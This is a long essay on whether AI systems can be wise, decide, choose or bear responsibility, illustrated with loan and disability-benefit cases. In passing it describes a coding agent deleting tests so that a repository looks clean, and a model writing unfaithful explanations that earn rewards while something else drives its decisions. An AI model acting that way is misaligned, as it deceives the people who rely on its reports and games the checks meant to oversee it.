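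A second study, with 474 people, confirmed the omission bias and found another that people did not share. Most of the models tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. Suppose a system answers "yes" in 30 of 100 runs when a bank asks "Should we grant the baker's loan?" and in 50 of 100 runs when it asks "Should we refuse the baker's loan?" The system appears to favour granting the loan 30 percent of the time judging by the first question, but 50 percent judging by the second. A consistent system's two "yes" rates would add up to 100 percent. These add up to 80, and the missing 20 points come from the system's tendency to answer "no". According to 404 Media, the gap between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 across the four models. Both biases appeared again in a third study, in which 491 people and the models considered everyday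 conflicts from Reddit.

Omission bias isn't always unwise. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a safe AI system might lean towards inaction when an action could be harmful under one of several conflicting norms. But they add that the system would need metacognition to regulate this tendency, and the systems Cheung and colleagues tested seem to lack that regulation. In a bank, turning down a new borrower counts as inaction, and so does letting an existing customer run up overdraft charges. A system that always preferred inaction could harm both customers. The preference for answering "no" is harder to defend, since the verb in the officer's question doesn't affect the baker's prospects.

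The fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025). The version tuned as a chatbot showed strong biases. The version without this tuning did not, and neither did Centaur, a version tuned on data from psychology experiments. So the biases probably come from the attempt to make chatbots behave well, and developers might be able to remove them. The four models date from 2024 or earlier, and their successors could do better or worse.

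The effect that Cheung and colleagues found is a problem for other tests of moral judgment. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that just changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' answers, and concluded that earlier claims about the moral judgments of language models do not stand. Forced choices can also hide refusals to answer. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet occasionally replied that an AI has no moral preferences or capacity to decide, and the researchers then told them to pick one of the options. These refusals might have been a kind of humility or just a trained phrase, but a reader can't tell which from a score that counts only the final choice.

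### How to train and test for wisdom

Developers usually train a model by scoring what it produces. Johnson and colleagues object that this can teach it to imitate a wise person's answers without reasoning wisely, since a human judge may like an answer for the wrong reasons. Like Amayuelas and colleagues on curiosity, they want the right process as well as the right behaviour. One of their proposals is to train a model first to recognise when a situation calls for a quality such as humility, and then to act accordingly. Another is to have the model state its strategy along with its answer and reward it only if both are right.

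The second proposal has a difficulty that they themselves describe. Models' explanations of their reasoning are often unfaithful, meaning they do not match what produced the answer. A model could learn to write "I should ask the mother" because the phrase earns a reward, while something else determines its decision. One way to check is to change the mother's reply and see whether the decision changes.

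Johnson and colleagues also consider the possibility that no amount of training will be enough, "just as no amount of language exposure will get a squirrel to talk". While a language model computes a token, its later layers send nothing back to its earlier ones. This may make it poorly suited to reflecting on its own thoughts, although models can do some planning, such as choosing a rhyme in advance. Developers could instead add separate components, such as a checkpoint that stops the system and makes it look for outside confirmation when its confidence falls below a threshold, or an auditor that checks each answer for contradictions.

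Most tests of machine metacognition measure calibration, meaning whether a system that says it is 70 percent sure is right 70 percent of the time. Nobody can score the bakery decision that way, because it has no agreed right answer. Johnson and colleagues suggest adapting the tests psychologists use for people, in which participants read about a social dilemma and reflect on what should happen next, and raters score their reflections against fixed criteria. The stories would have to be new and detailed, and some should concern the AI's own conduct, such as whether to carry out an ethically doubtful request. Raters would need to be careful, because a model can easily fill its answer with remarks about other perspectives. Johnson and colleagues concede that no test can replace real-world experience, and conclude that people should introduce such systems slowly.

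### Does wisdom question goals?

In *Architectural Wisdom* (2026), Chang argues that intelligence means pursuing a given goal, while wisdom means asking whether anyone should pursue it at all. For example, a painkiller can relieve a patient's back pain but mask an injury, which then gets worse. Similarly, a coding agent told to clean up a software repository might delete the tests that would have revealed faults. Chang wants AI systems to have a separate layer that determines, before they act, how far ahead to count the consequences, whose interests to include, and which losses would be irreversible. He doesn't claim that this would make a system wise in the human sense.

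Chang considers the objection that a sufficiently intelligent system would take all this into account anyway. His main reply is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can be combined with any final goal. A superintelligent machine that turned the universe into paperclips would not have made a reasoning error if making paperclips were its only goal. Chang also notes that faults such as flattery and unfaithful reasoning have persisted as models have become more capable.

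His everyday examples don't support the distinction as well as the paperclips do. Whoever asked for a clean repository also wanted working software, so an agent that deletes the tests has misunderstood the request. The patient wants a healthy back more than an hour's relief. In both cases the immediate goal conflicts with another goal the person already has, and discovering the conflict takes intelligence. The paperclip machine has no other goal that could count against making paperclips. It could reject its goal only by some other standard, such as concern for the people in its way, and more intelligence would not supply one. Aristotle required good character for a similar reason.

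The people who design and govern Chang's layer would set its standards. He compares one of its functions to Odysseus binding himself before his ship passed the Sirens so that he could not follow their song. The comparison is apt, but the rope only held Odysseus to a decision he had been wise enough to make. Likewise, a system with good built-in limits might behave well because its designers were wise. Chang admits that wisdom and intelligence are not sharply separated, and the persistence of flattery shows only that greater capability has not eliminated it so far.

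Much wisdom also doesn't involve questioning goals. Daphne never doubts that her patient should recover. A lender usually shouldn't set its own goals either. If a bank tells its system to cut defaults by a fifth, the easiest method may be to refuse everyone with an irregular income. A wise loan officer would notice this and tell her manager rather than quietly replace the target with one she preferred. The machine equivalent would be to reliably report such conflicts to someone with the authority to resolve them, which Chang's design also includes.

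### Living in the world

Some philosophers would say that none of these designs could produce wisdom, because a machine has no life to learn from. *Can we Expect AI to be Wise?* (Peschl, Wagenender and colleagues, 2025) argues that wisdom is "fundamentally about being alive". People learn about the world through their bodies and relationships, and what they encounter changes them. The paper calls this responsive relationship "resonance", a term from the sociologist Hartmut Rosa. A language model has access to the world only through texts and images that people have already made. The paper adds that because the model extrapolates from past patterns, it cannot help create a future that breaks with them.

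They also report an online survey in which 144 people described when they experience resonance. Participants mentioned nature, empathy, personal growth and belonging. Peschl and colleagues take this as support for a close link between resonance and wisdom, but they gave participants a definition of resonance and asked when they perceived it, so the link to wisdom comes from their theory. If being wise means being alive in this way, machines lack wisdom by definition, but a bank can't use that definition to predict how a machine would treat the baker.

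We can judge advice by its content, whatever its source. "Find out who else lives in the house" is good advice whether it comes from an old banker, a proverb or a program. But a book of proverbs can give wise advice without being wise. Before relying on a system for decisions, a bank needs to know that the system's advice will stay good in cases nobody foresaw, and a lifetime of experience could make a difference there. Someone who has been bankrupt may guess that a customer has stopped opening her letters out of shame. Memoirs and internet forums describe that feeling too, so a model may have learned about it second-hand. A bank could investigate how much the second-hand version leaves out by giving the same difficult files to its system and to experienced officers.

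Judging advice by its content is also harder than it seems. Maximilian Maier, one of Cheung's co-authors, told Dolan about another study in which people rated advice from language models as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than an expert ethicist's. An officer who asks whether to refuse the baker's loan reads a thoughtful answer, but doesn't see the equally thoughtful one she would have received if she had asked whether to grant it.

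The objection also holds that the adviser should have something at stake. If the baker's mother loses her home, nothing happens to the loan system, whereas an officer may lie awake over it. But a stake can also corrupt judgment. An officer who gets a bonus for every loan has plenty at stake, and courts keep judges off cases in which they have an interest. People want the officer to care about the mother, which is a matter of character in Aristotle's sense. Tests can show whether a system reliably protects her interests, but not whether it cares about her.

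### How steady is human wisdom?

The comparison so far has assumed that the officer is wise. In *Wisdom Reconsidered* (2025), Smith, Dorfman and colleagues followed 499 North American adults for a year and repeatedly asked them to recall a bad experience in detail. Participants rated how much they had used four features of wise thinking: intellectual humility, recognising uncertainty and change, taking other perspectives, and looking for a compromise.

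The four ratings fitted a network of distinct but related features better than a single underlying trait of wisdom. People's use of these features varied between situations and was less stable over time than their personality traits or well-being. Patterns that held between people did not always hold within one person. (Fast typists may make fewer mistakes than slow ones, although each of them makes more when hurrying.) So the baker may know that one officer is usually more open-minded than her colleagues, but cannot tell from that how the officer will think on the afternoon she receives the file.

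These are people's own reports about their private troubles, so they do not show how wisely anyone decided. A bank's training and routines might make officers steadier at work than they are at home. Some variation is also appropriate, because not every problem calls for a compromise. But changing a label from "Case 1" to "(A)" is not a good reason for a model's answer to change.

The findings still pose a problem for the view that only a wise decider may decide. If "wise" means wise on every occasion, few people qualify. If it means capable of wisdom and sometimes using it, the officer qualifies even on a day when she signs the bakery loan without asking about the house, and the requirement does little to protect the mother. A rule about the decision itself would protect her better, for example that nobody may accept a home as security without hearing from everyone who lives there. A bank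 could apply that rule to both officers and software.

Circumstances may also make people wiser. Smith and colleagues found that when people reported more distress than usual and also viewed their situation from a greater distance than usual, they reported more wise thinking three months later. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) describes an attempt to encourage such thinking deliberately. Most researchers have believed that people's general readiness to admit they may be wrong is hard to change. The study used a language model to lead people through a structured conversation about their own beliefs and found that this readiness can change. The model doesn't have to be humble itself to have this effect.

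## Does a machine decide, or only calculate?

Programmers say that a program "decides" whether two passwords match, and nobody minds. But when a program decides whether a baker gets her loan, some people object that it has only calculated a result, and that deciding takes something more. Several writers have tried to say what more it takes, and they don't all agree.

### Weizenbaum's two claims

Joseph Weizenbaum wrote one of the first chatbots, ELIZA, at MIT in the 1960s. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist by picking keywords out of the user's sentences and turning them into questions. As Berry recounts in *The Limits of Computation* (2023), people who talked to DOCTOR soon became emotionally involved with it. Some psychiatrists suggested using such programs with patients, according to Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine*. This appalled Weizenbaum,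 and in 1976 he published *Computer Power and Human Reason*, in which he argued for limits on what people hand over to computers.

According to Just Tech's summary of *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum distinguished deciding, a computation that can be programmed, from choosing, which comes from judgment and so can take account of things outside mathematics, such as emotions. In a passage that Berry quotes in *Judging Computation* (2024), Weizenbaum denied that computers exercise judgment, because they would reach a result by logic alone, through a process "which could have only one outcome".

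A language model that samples its words may approve a loan on one run and refuse it on the next, but that brings it no closer to judgment. So the real problem can't be that a calculation has only one possible outcome. The more serious part of Weizenbaum's complaint is about what the result depends on.

He also argued that people ought not to give computers judicial or psychiatric decisions to make. He accepted that computers can make such decisions, and that some may be correct, but he held that they always reach them "on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

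Weizenbaum had two reasons for this, and only the first depends on the state of technology. He wrote that since nobody yet knew how to make computers wise, people should not yet give them tasks that demand wisdom. He also wrote that some limits have nothing to do with what computers can do, because respect, understanding and love "are not technical problems". He thought a machine's intelligence would always be alien to human concerns, since people learn some things only by having a human body and others only by being treated as human beings by other people.

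It is less clear why the basis for a decision should be unacceptable when the decision is right. Suppose two banks correctly refuse the same applicant, one because her debts exceed her income and the other because people with her first name tend to default. She has a complaint against the second bank that she doesn't have against the first. But a program can also refuse her because of her debts, at least in the sense that it would have approved her if they had been smaller. Weizenbaum's defenders have to show that no computer can refuse her for that reason in the sense that matters.

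People can also calculate when they should judge. Weizenbaum quoted Hannah Arendt's remark that certain policymakers "did not judge; they calculated". A loan officer who reads a number off a scoring sheet and looks at nothing else does the same. Judging and calculating are therefore two ways of reaching a result, and a further argument is needed to show that machines can only calculate.

### Opposite words for a similar contrast

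The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith contrasts reckoning with judgment. In the abstract of his talk *Reckoning and Judgment*, he describes reckoning as the calculative rationality that computers excel at, and he includes both deep learning and the earlier generation of AI in this. The University of Toronto's notice of his 2019 book on the subject gives his account of judgment as "dispassionate, deliberative thought grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". Since this definition includes ethical commitment, making a system more accurate would improve its reckoning without bringing it closer to judgment.

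Pope Francis made a similar distinction when he spoke to G7 leaders in June 2024. According to the prepared text in the Holy See Press Office's *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia* (2024), a machine makes "a technical choice" between possibilities, using either fixed criteria or statistical inference. Human beings also choose, but "in their hearts are capable of deciding". Francis connected deciding with practical evaluation and *phronesis*, the Greek term for practical wisdom.

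So Weizenbaum let machines decide but not choose, and Francis let them choose but not decide.

| Writer | What machines do | What people can also do |
|---|---|---|
| Weizenbaum | Decide | Choose |
| Cantwell Smith | Reckon | Judge |
| Francis | Choose | Decide |

The writers also differ about what people add to calculation when they decide. Cantwell Smith describes judgment as dispassionate, Weizenbaum says it can include emotions, and Francis located deciding in the heart. A machine could lack all three capacities, but anyone who cites these writers together needs to say which capacity a loan decision requires.

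Francis's main example was software that helps judges decide whether a prisoner may serve a sentence at home. He objected that people are always developing and can surprise us, and that a machine cannot take this into account. In one sense a forecast does allow for surprises. A 30 percent risk of reoffending implies that seven in ten such prisoners will not reoffend, though it doesn't identify them. A judge who meets a prisoner may or may not be able to tell whether that prisoner is one of the seven. The difference between choosing and deciding doesn't settle this, because it is a question of fact.

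### Keshet's argument, premise by premise

Keshet tries to show exactly what a language model lacks. He argues from four premises that language models are not fit subjects of moral responsibility.

The first claim, that only an agent whose actions express its commitments can be responsible, fits deliberate lies better than carelessness. People blame an officer who forgets to send a warning letter, even though forgetting doesn't express a commitment. Keshet could reply that the officer had a commitment to do her job and failed to live up to it.

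The second premise is that such an agent must have thoughts that mean something to it and be able to take its actions as its own. Keshet illustrates this with promising. Suppose an officer promises the baker that she will phone on Friday. The officer understands that she has committed herself to the call. On Friday evening she can recognise whether she kept her word, and she can stand by the promise or disown it. Keshet thinks that a system whose words have meaning only for other people has no standpoint from which to do any of this.

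Under the third premise, free will means acting for reasons, regarding one's actions as one's own and controlling them. Those actions can still have causes. The conclusion would follow without this premise, but the premise explains why Keshet thinks randomness is irrelevant. On this view, an action is free because the agent is its author, even if it is predictable.

Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise, that language models have no thoughts of their own and cannot take their outputs as their own. Besides the older arguments about symbols and meaning, Keshet appeals to how developers train the models. Training rewards correct prediction of the next token, so in his view it teaches statistical regularities in language, not truth. This describes only the first stage of training. In later stages, developers often have a model write complete answers, to mathematics problems for example,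 and reward the correct ones, so the reward does depend on truth. But rewarding correct answers doesn't prove that they mean anything to the model, so Keshet can give up this argument and keep the premise.

Keshet also argues that models have no unified perspective from which they endorse or disown what they produce. He thinks this is true even of reasoning models, which may write out several solutions to a problem and pick the one that comes up most often. He sees this as selection by likelihood, consistency or an external score, because in his view the model does not understand the solutions as competing reasons or adopt one as its own conclusion.

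Finally, the claim in his title, that sampling is not choosing, is hard to disagree with. When the loan model's scores favour "approve" but a random draw produces "refuse", nothing about the baker explains the result. An engineer can also remove the randomness by setting the temperature to zero, and nobody would say that this took away the model's freedom.

But the draw is only the last step. The model first computes the scores from everything in the baker's file, and changing the file can change the scores. If the system chooses at all, it does so while computing them. Similarly, an officer who narrows her options to two and then tosses a coin has done her thinking before the toss. So Keshet can be right about sampling even if some machines choose.

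### Does a mechanism rule out reasons?

A complete mechanical description of a system does not rule out that it acts for reasons. If it did, people would never act for reasons either. Keshet describes a language model as a mapping from inputs to probabilities, and a neuroscientist could similarly describe the officer's brain as cells exchanging electrical and chemical signals. That description would leave out the baker's missed payments, yet the officer refused the loan because of them. List quotes Daniel Dennett's similar point that people are "made of mindless robots and nothing else", where the robots are cells.

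List explains that a system can have several correct descriptions at different levels. A computer can be described as electricity flowing through microchips or as running a spreadsheet, and no software engineer could do her job without the second description. A description of the loan system in terms of goals and beliefs may likewise be correct alongside the one in terms of tokens and weights.

List uses the same idea to answer the worry that a deterministic program never has alternatives. Given the full state of the machine, including the numbers its random draw will use, only one output can follow. But to explain the refusal, we would mention only facts such as the missed payments and the bank's instruction to limit losses, and those facts are compatible with approval as well as refusal. List argues that this second description is the one that matters for choice, in machines and in people.

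A sceptic can object that a coin toss also looks open if we leave out enough detail, and a coin doesn't choose. List agrees about the coin, and counts openness as a choice only if the best explanation of the system treats it as an agent with goals. That restriction is sensible, but it means that the argument about levels can't establish that a machine chooses, and only removes one reason for thinking that it can't.

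Besides arguing from the mechanism, Keshet answers four objections in an appendix to his paper. In response to Dennett's intentional stance, he argues that treating a system as if it had beliefs helps us predict it but doesn't give it thoughts of its own. His other replies are more relevant to reasons.

Functionalists define a mental state by its causes and effects, so they hold that a machine with the right organisation would have the same mental states as a person. Keshet replies that matching a person's inputs and outputs does not show that the machine's states mean anything to it. But functionalists also require the right organisation between input and output. Keshet further argues that no functional organisation is enough without meaning and ownership. This assumes the point in dispute, since functionalists think that meaning and ownership consist in the right organisation.

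Compatibilists think that people can be free even if everything they do has a cause, provided that they respond to reasons in the right way. Keshet accepts this standard but says that models fail it because they follow statistical correlations rather than respond to reasons. These may be two descriptions of the same process. If a system has learned correlations that lead it to refuse applicants whose debts exceed their incomes and approve them once they have paid off the debts, it is responding to debt.

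Whether a machine responds to reasons can be tested, and the results so far are mixed. GPT-4's advice on a suspected heart attack changed sensibly when the user said that an ambulance was coming. But other models changed their answers to moral dilemmas when researchers only relabelled the options. Irrelevant details also sway loan officers, so responding to reasons is a matter of degree.

Keshet also wants the system to recognise reasons as reasons. A loan officer can explain why large debts count against a loan, and can add that they would matter less if a wealthy aunt had guaranteed it. A language model can write the same explanation. That is evidence of recognition, and the question can still be tested, unless recognition requires an inner understanding that no text could show. Keshet seems to think it does. If so, his conclusion depends on his view of meaning, and the details of sampling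 and training add little to it.

The last objection in the appendix is that models produce good moral arguments. Keshet replies that a model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep promises and justify breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two or treat either as binding. This inconsistency is real and should worry a bank, but a model normally doesn't have access to the other conversation. A fairer test would show it both answers, ask which it stands by, and check whether its later decisions agree with its reply.

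### Agents that keep plans

Keshet discusses models that answer questions and models that reason before answering. He does not discuss agents that store a plan, act on it over several days and revise it, although he intends his argument to cover any system that predicts and samples tokens.

Suppose an AI loan agent writes in its notes on Monday, "Phone the baker on Friday unless her accounts have arrived." The accounts arrive on Wednesday. On Friday the agent reads its note, doesn't phone, and records why. Its earlier output has constrained a later one, and the agent has changed course for a good reason. This looks more like keeping a commitment than anything an AI does in a single answer.

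Keshet could reply that the agent produced every line of the notes by sampling tokens. The earlier answer applies here too, since the officer's brain also carried out each step of her plan by some mechanism. He could add that an alarm clock also carries Monday's instructions forward to Friday, but a clock would ring whether or not the accounts had arrived.

The objection is stronger when it concerns whether the agent regards a plan as its own. The bank could add a plan to the agent's notes that the agent never made. If the agent followed this plan exactly as it follows its own, then keeping notes would not show that it regards any plan as its own. The agent would come closer to showing this if it noticed that the plan conflicted with what it had been doing and asked who had written it. But following the planted plan would not prove that the agent has no commitments. A person with severe amnesia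 might follow a forged diary, and we would not conclude that he has none.

Such agents therefore weaken Keshet's fourth premise if "taking one's actions as one's own" is read functionally. They don't weaken it on the inner reading, because notes can't show that a promise means anything to the agent that recorded it.

### List's case for free will in machines

List asks what ordinary people, courts and social scientists assume when they say that somebody acted freely, and arrives at three conditions. The agent must act towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. It must have alternatives to choose from, and those states must make the difference to what it does. A premeditated crime meets all three conditions, but harm that someone causes while sleepwalking does not.

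Some philosophers would drop the second condition. When Martin Luther refused to withdraw his criticism of the Church, he supposedly said that he could do no other, yet most of us regard his refusal as free. List thinks Luther could have given in, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do.

Under the third condition, List's intention to vote "yes" at a meeting makes the difference to his raising his arm if he would not have raised it without the intention, and would also have raised it in similar circumstances with the intention. A bank can test its loan system the same way. Suppose the system refuses 90 of the 100 applicants whose incomes it has recorded as doubtful. The bank changes the record to "confirmed" and runs the files again. If the refusals drop to 15, the recorded doubt was making the difference in most cases. If it still refuses 88, the doubt was not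 the cause, even if the system cites it in every letter.

List does not claim that any existing system meets all the conditions. On the first, he mentions the worry that models give inconsistent answers to different prompts and so may have no stable beliefs. He cites Levinstein and Herrmann in response, who argue that accurate beliefs could help a model predict text, so whether models have beliefs is largely an empirical question. He also cites Gurnee and Tegmark's discovery of components inside language models that encode where places are and when events happened. Another philosopher, Martela, goes further, arguing that some agents built on language models already have free will in a functional sense.

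The evidence on machine intentions supports a view between these positions. Some systems pursue an aim within a task and change course when the aim is already secure. If that is enough for goal-directed agency, List's second condition, that the agent had alternatives, adds little difficulty, because explaining an action by a goal already assumes it. Whether a system meets the third condition depends on the system and the task. For example, if a bank's system rejects applicants because of how an officer phrased her question, the rejections result from the wording rather than from any belief about the applicants.

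List also tries to avoid attributing free will too widely. He excludes thermostats and simple chess computers because we can explain them equally well without mentioning choice. A chess computer follows a rule that determines the next board position from the current one. He concedes in a footnote that the chess example is open to challenge, because we may need to refer to the computer's goal to state the rule, so the case for excluding thermostats is stronger.

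By this standard, a system becomes a candidate for free will when its complexity makes other explanations impractical. List treats a good explanation in terms of agency as evidence of free will, not as what free will consists in, so he can deny that freedom depends on our ignorance. If researchers found a simple account of what happens inside a language model, he can say that the model would not stop being free because of the discovery. But the evidence for its freedom would be weaker, and he would have to stop attributing free will to the model if the simpler account worked just as well.

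Many AI systems act only when someone prompts them, but this doesn't show that the prompter makes their decisions. A loan officer makes her own decisions even though she waits for applications. List compares a system that waits for prompts to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant for part of the time. He imagines a drone that watches a coastline for months and responds to threats that nobody defined in advance.

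Free will, as List defines it, does not require consciousness. Nor is it sufficient for moral responsibility, which also requires the capacity for moral thought. List thinks great apes probably have free will without being morally responsible. He and Keshet could therefore agree that no current system deserves blame, but they disagree about whether a system can choose without thoughts that mean something to it.

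List applies the same conditions to companies, which social scientists often explain as agents that choose between options. The decider in the baker's case could therefore be either the loan system or the bank, since the bank may itself be an agent and the loan system only a part of it, like a department.

### When reasons run out

So far, we have treated choosing as responding to reasons. The philosopher Ruth Chang studies choices that reasons don't settle. Suppose a bank can make one more loan and must choose between a baker who would revive an empty street and a nurse who would start a home-care service. The bank investigates fully and finds that neither choice is better overall.

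Chang argues that when neither option seems better, it is often a mistake to call them equally good. If the two were equal, any small improvement in one would make it the better choice. Yet if the baker's loan became worth another $100 to the bank, the choice would be no easier. Chang calls such options "on a par", meaning that they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equal. Other philosophers think that it is merely vague which option is better.

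In such a case, Chang holds, a person can commit herself to one option instead of picking at random, and the commitment gives her a new reason to choose it. Someone who commits herself to a career in nursing rather than law becomes, in part, a person for whom nursing matters more. Chang gives commitment this power only where the other reasons have not settled the matter, so people cannot justify whatever they want simply by wanting it enough.

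The final step of a language model cannot represent two options as on a par, because it uses scores, and any two scores are either equal or one is higher. If the baker and the nurse both score 1, each has a 50 percent chance of getting the loan at temperature 1. Raising the baker's score to 1.1 raises her chance to 52.5 percent. At temperature zero, the same small improvement gets her the loan every time, whereas Chang says a small improvement should not settle a choice between options on a par.

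That does not show that the whole system cannot recognise hard choices. A model can write that neither loan is better and that another $100 would not change this, and an agent could report this to an officer before anyone chooses. The agent could also imitate the next step by selecting the baker, recording that the bank now gives priority to the town centre, and applying this priority to later applications even when that means giving something up. On the functional reading, this does much of what a commitment does for a person.

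But the record would bind the bank, not the agent. An engineer could delete it, and nothing would suggest that the agent had lost something it cared about. A person who gives up a commitment, by contrast, has changed her own mind. Chang's idea also requires someone whose life the commitment shapes, and current evidence gives no reason to think that a loan agent has such a life. The bank can still adopt the priority itself and tell the system to follow it.

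### Three senses of deciding

Much of the disagreement disappears if we separate three things that people mean by "decide".

**Settling an outcome** means that what happens depends on what the decider does. A loan system settles an outcome when its output goes straight into the bank's ledger, and a lottery settles one too. Machines clearly decide in this sense, and all the writers discussed here could accept that, although Francis would call it choosing rather than deciding.

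**Settling an outcome for reasons** means that the result depends on considerations that bear on the case, and would change if they changed. The evidence shows that some machines do this for some tasks. It does not show that language models do it in general, since the wording of a question or the label on an option can also determine their answer. A bank has to test its own system by altering files and comparing the results. Keshet would say that even a perfect score doesn't show that the system recognizes reasons as reasons, but the score still matters to the baker who wants to know whether the bank refused her because of her debts or her name.

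**Committing to an outcome and answering for it** is the most demanding sense. The decider stands by the result, explains it to the people it affects, accepts criticism and puts mistakes right. Agents can do parts of this, such as keeping a plan, producing an explanation and correcting a record. But a system can produce an explanation for whichever result it happened to sample, and doing so does not make it answerable. Nobody has shown that a machine regards a decision as its own, and it has no money to compensate the baker and no job to lose. Weizenbaum warned in 1972 that if no human being is responsible for "what the machine says", nobody has any basis for challenging it.

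## If a machine lacks these capacities, is it wrong to let it decide?

Weizenbaum thought people ought not to give computers certain decisions, even ones the computers would get right. A machine's lack of wisdom or concern doesn't establish this by itself. The objector also needs a premise linking that lack to the wrongness of delegating the decision, and there are several candidates.

Suppose a former bus driver with multiple sclerosis applies to a government agency for a disability benefit. On good days she can walk to the shops, and on bad days she can't get out of bed. Her doctor examined her on a good day and wrote that she walked without help. The agency's system processes her form and medical records and rejects her claim, and no official looks at the file. She could object to the decision in five ways, each with its own linking premise.

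| Linking premise | What the decider would need | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| A machine's decision will be less accurate | Theory of mind, curiosity and wisdom, as far as they improve results | Functional |
| It will not be made for the right reasons | Intentions, in the sense of acting for reasons | Functional, or inner if the decider must understand the reasons |
| Another person owes her understanding | Concern for her and awareness of what is at stake | Inner |
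| Someone must answer for the decision | Nothing, if a person or organisation answers for it | Neither |
| Only some bodies have the authority to decide | Nothing, if the law authorises the procedure | Neither |

We can test each objection by asking whether it would still apply if she were slightly less ill than the law requires and the refusal were therefore correct.

### Will the decision be less accurate?

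An official with the right capacities might have caught the problem with the doctor's note. With theory of mind, he could recognise that someone who is used to playing down her illness may write "I manage" when she doesn't. Curiosity would lead him to ask about the rest of the week, and wisdom would help him judge how much one examination proves. Solove and Matsumi (2024) warn that automated decisions often rely too much on quantifiable data and leave out the rest, which changes the nature of the decision. For example, a form with a box for how many metres the driver can walk has no place to record that the distance varies from day to day.

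For this premise, though, the capacities matter only because they improve results, which a machine can sometimes achieve without them. An airbag system decides within a fraction of a second whether to inflate the bag, and a mistake can kill someone. Nobody would want a wise person to make that decision instead, even though the system has only sensors and a threshold.

The law professor Aziz Huq (2020) argues more broadly, in *A Right to a Human Decision*, that machine-learning tools often make fewer errors than most people on tasks that both can perform. He cites a study of domestic violence cases in which switching from judges' decisions to machine-led ones could have cut the rate of repeat offending from 20 to 10 percent, though he notes that critics doubt anyone can predict whether a particular person will be violent. Huq was writing about programs that make predictions from large numbers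 of past cases. A language model that reads medical notes is a different kind of system, so the agency would have to test its own system.

A single accuracy score would not be enough, because errors can affect some groups more than others. Suppose the system refuses 20 percent of eligible applicants and pays 10 percent of ineligible ones in every district. In a district where 50 of 100 applicants are eligible, it makes 55 refusals, of which 10 are wrong. In a district where 20 of 100 are eligible, it makes 76 refusals, of which 4 are wrong. An eligible person is equally likely to be refused in both districts, but 18 percent of refusals are wrong in the first and 5 percent in the second. Huq explains that tools generally can't equalise all the common measures of error at once, and that returning the decisions to people does not solve the problem, so someone still has to choose which inequality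 matters more.

The accuracy premise therefore supports whichever decider does better in a fair test. If the driver's refusal was correct, it gives her no complaint.

### A right to a well-calibrated machine

Huq discusses a real case that resembles the driver's. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, was denied federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. According to the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, the mistake came to light only when "one conscientious human being" looked into the result. The story seems to show that people need a right to a human decision.

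Huq disagrees, arguing that a mistake does not by itself prove that anyone wronged Taylor. Criminal courts convict people on proof beyond reasonable doubt, and so accept that they will sometimes convict the innocent. He thinks the important question is whether the system that classified Taylor was flawed. If it was, she was owed a better system, and an error-prone official would be a poor substitute. He tentatively calls this "a right to a well-calibrated machine decision". By "well-calibrated" he means that the system doesn't rely on flawed training data and meets the industry's common standards of performance. This is broader than the usual meaning, which is that a system's confidence matches its accuracy. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* points out that he does not want governments to replace all their human decision-makers immediately.

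More surprisingly, he claims that letting people appeal to an official can make matters worse. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* gives the example of school grades. If the challenges come mostly from wealthy parents whose children deserved their low grades, and officials wrongly raise some of those grades, the total number of errors goes up.

The same can happen with benefits. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 400 are eligible. The system refuses 50 eligible applicants and pays 50 ineligible ones. Officials then hear the appeals and are right nine times out of ten, regardless of the system's decision.

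| | No appeals | All 600 refused applicants appeal | The 50 wrongly refused and 100 others appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| Wrongly paid | 50 | 105 | 60 |
| Total errors | 100 | 110 | 65 |

If everyone appeals, the officials pay 45 eligible people but also 55 who don't qualify. If appeals come mainly from people with a good case, the number of errors falls by a third. So the effect depends on who appeals, which an agency can find out.

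The total also gives every error equal weight, but refusing a disabled woman her income is surely worse than paying someone who narrowly fails to qualify. If a wrong refusal is even 1.25 times as bad as a wrong payment, appeals do more good than harm in the middle column too.

Huq also worries that individual appeals take up time that officials could spend testing the system. A test could reveal that it misjudges everyone whose illness comes and goes, and correcting that would help far more people than one successful appeal. But the driver needs her money now, and the agency may be slow to run the test. Huq acknowledges that agencies can have financial reasons to leave their records uncorrected. He allows that individual reviews can help diagnose wider problems, which is a good reason to keep them. His reference to industry standards is also a weak point, because every system on the market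 might handle multiple sclerosis badly.

### Were these the right reasons?

An accurate system could still refuse the driver because of her postcode. The agency can test for this by changing details in her file and checking whether the decision changes, but that won't satisfy someone who thinks whatever makes the decision must also understand the reasons for it.

Huq replies that public bodies often act without giving reasons. The US Supreme Court declines to hear most cases brought to it without explaining why, and legislators pass laws without agreeing on what every clause means. He also argues that machine decisions rest on human reasons, which people supply long before a system assesses an applicant, when they choose what it should predict and which data it should learn from. Those reasons may even be harder to manipulate afterwards than the ones a court gives.

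This works well for the airbag, because its engineers knew in advance what matters in a crash. The designers of the benefit system may never have considered an applicant who can walk on Tuesday but not on Wednesday. In that case, nobody had a reason to treat one good day as typical of her week. She has a fair complaint, but the agency could address it by redesigning the system to ask about bad days.

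She may also object that the system judged her by what is true of other people. Huq answers that machines can use evidence about individuals and that people also rely on generalisations. Governments, for example, require seat belts and vaccinations because of what is true of whole populations.

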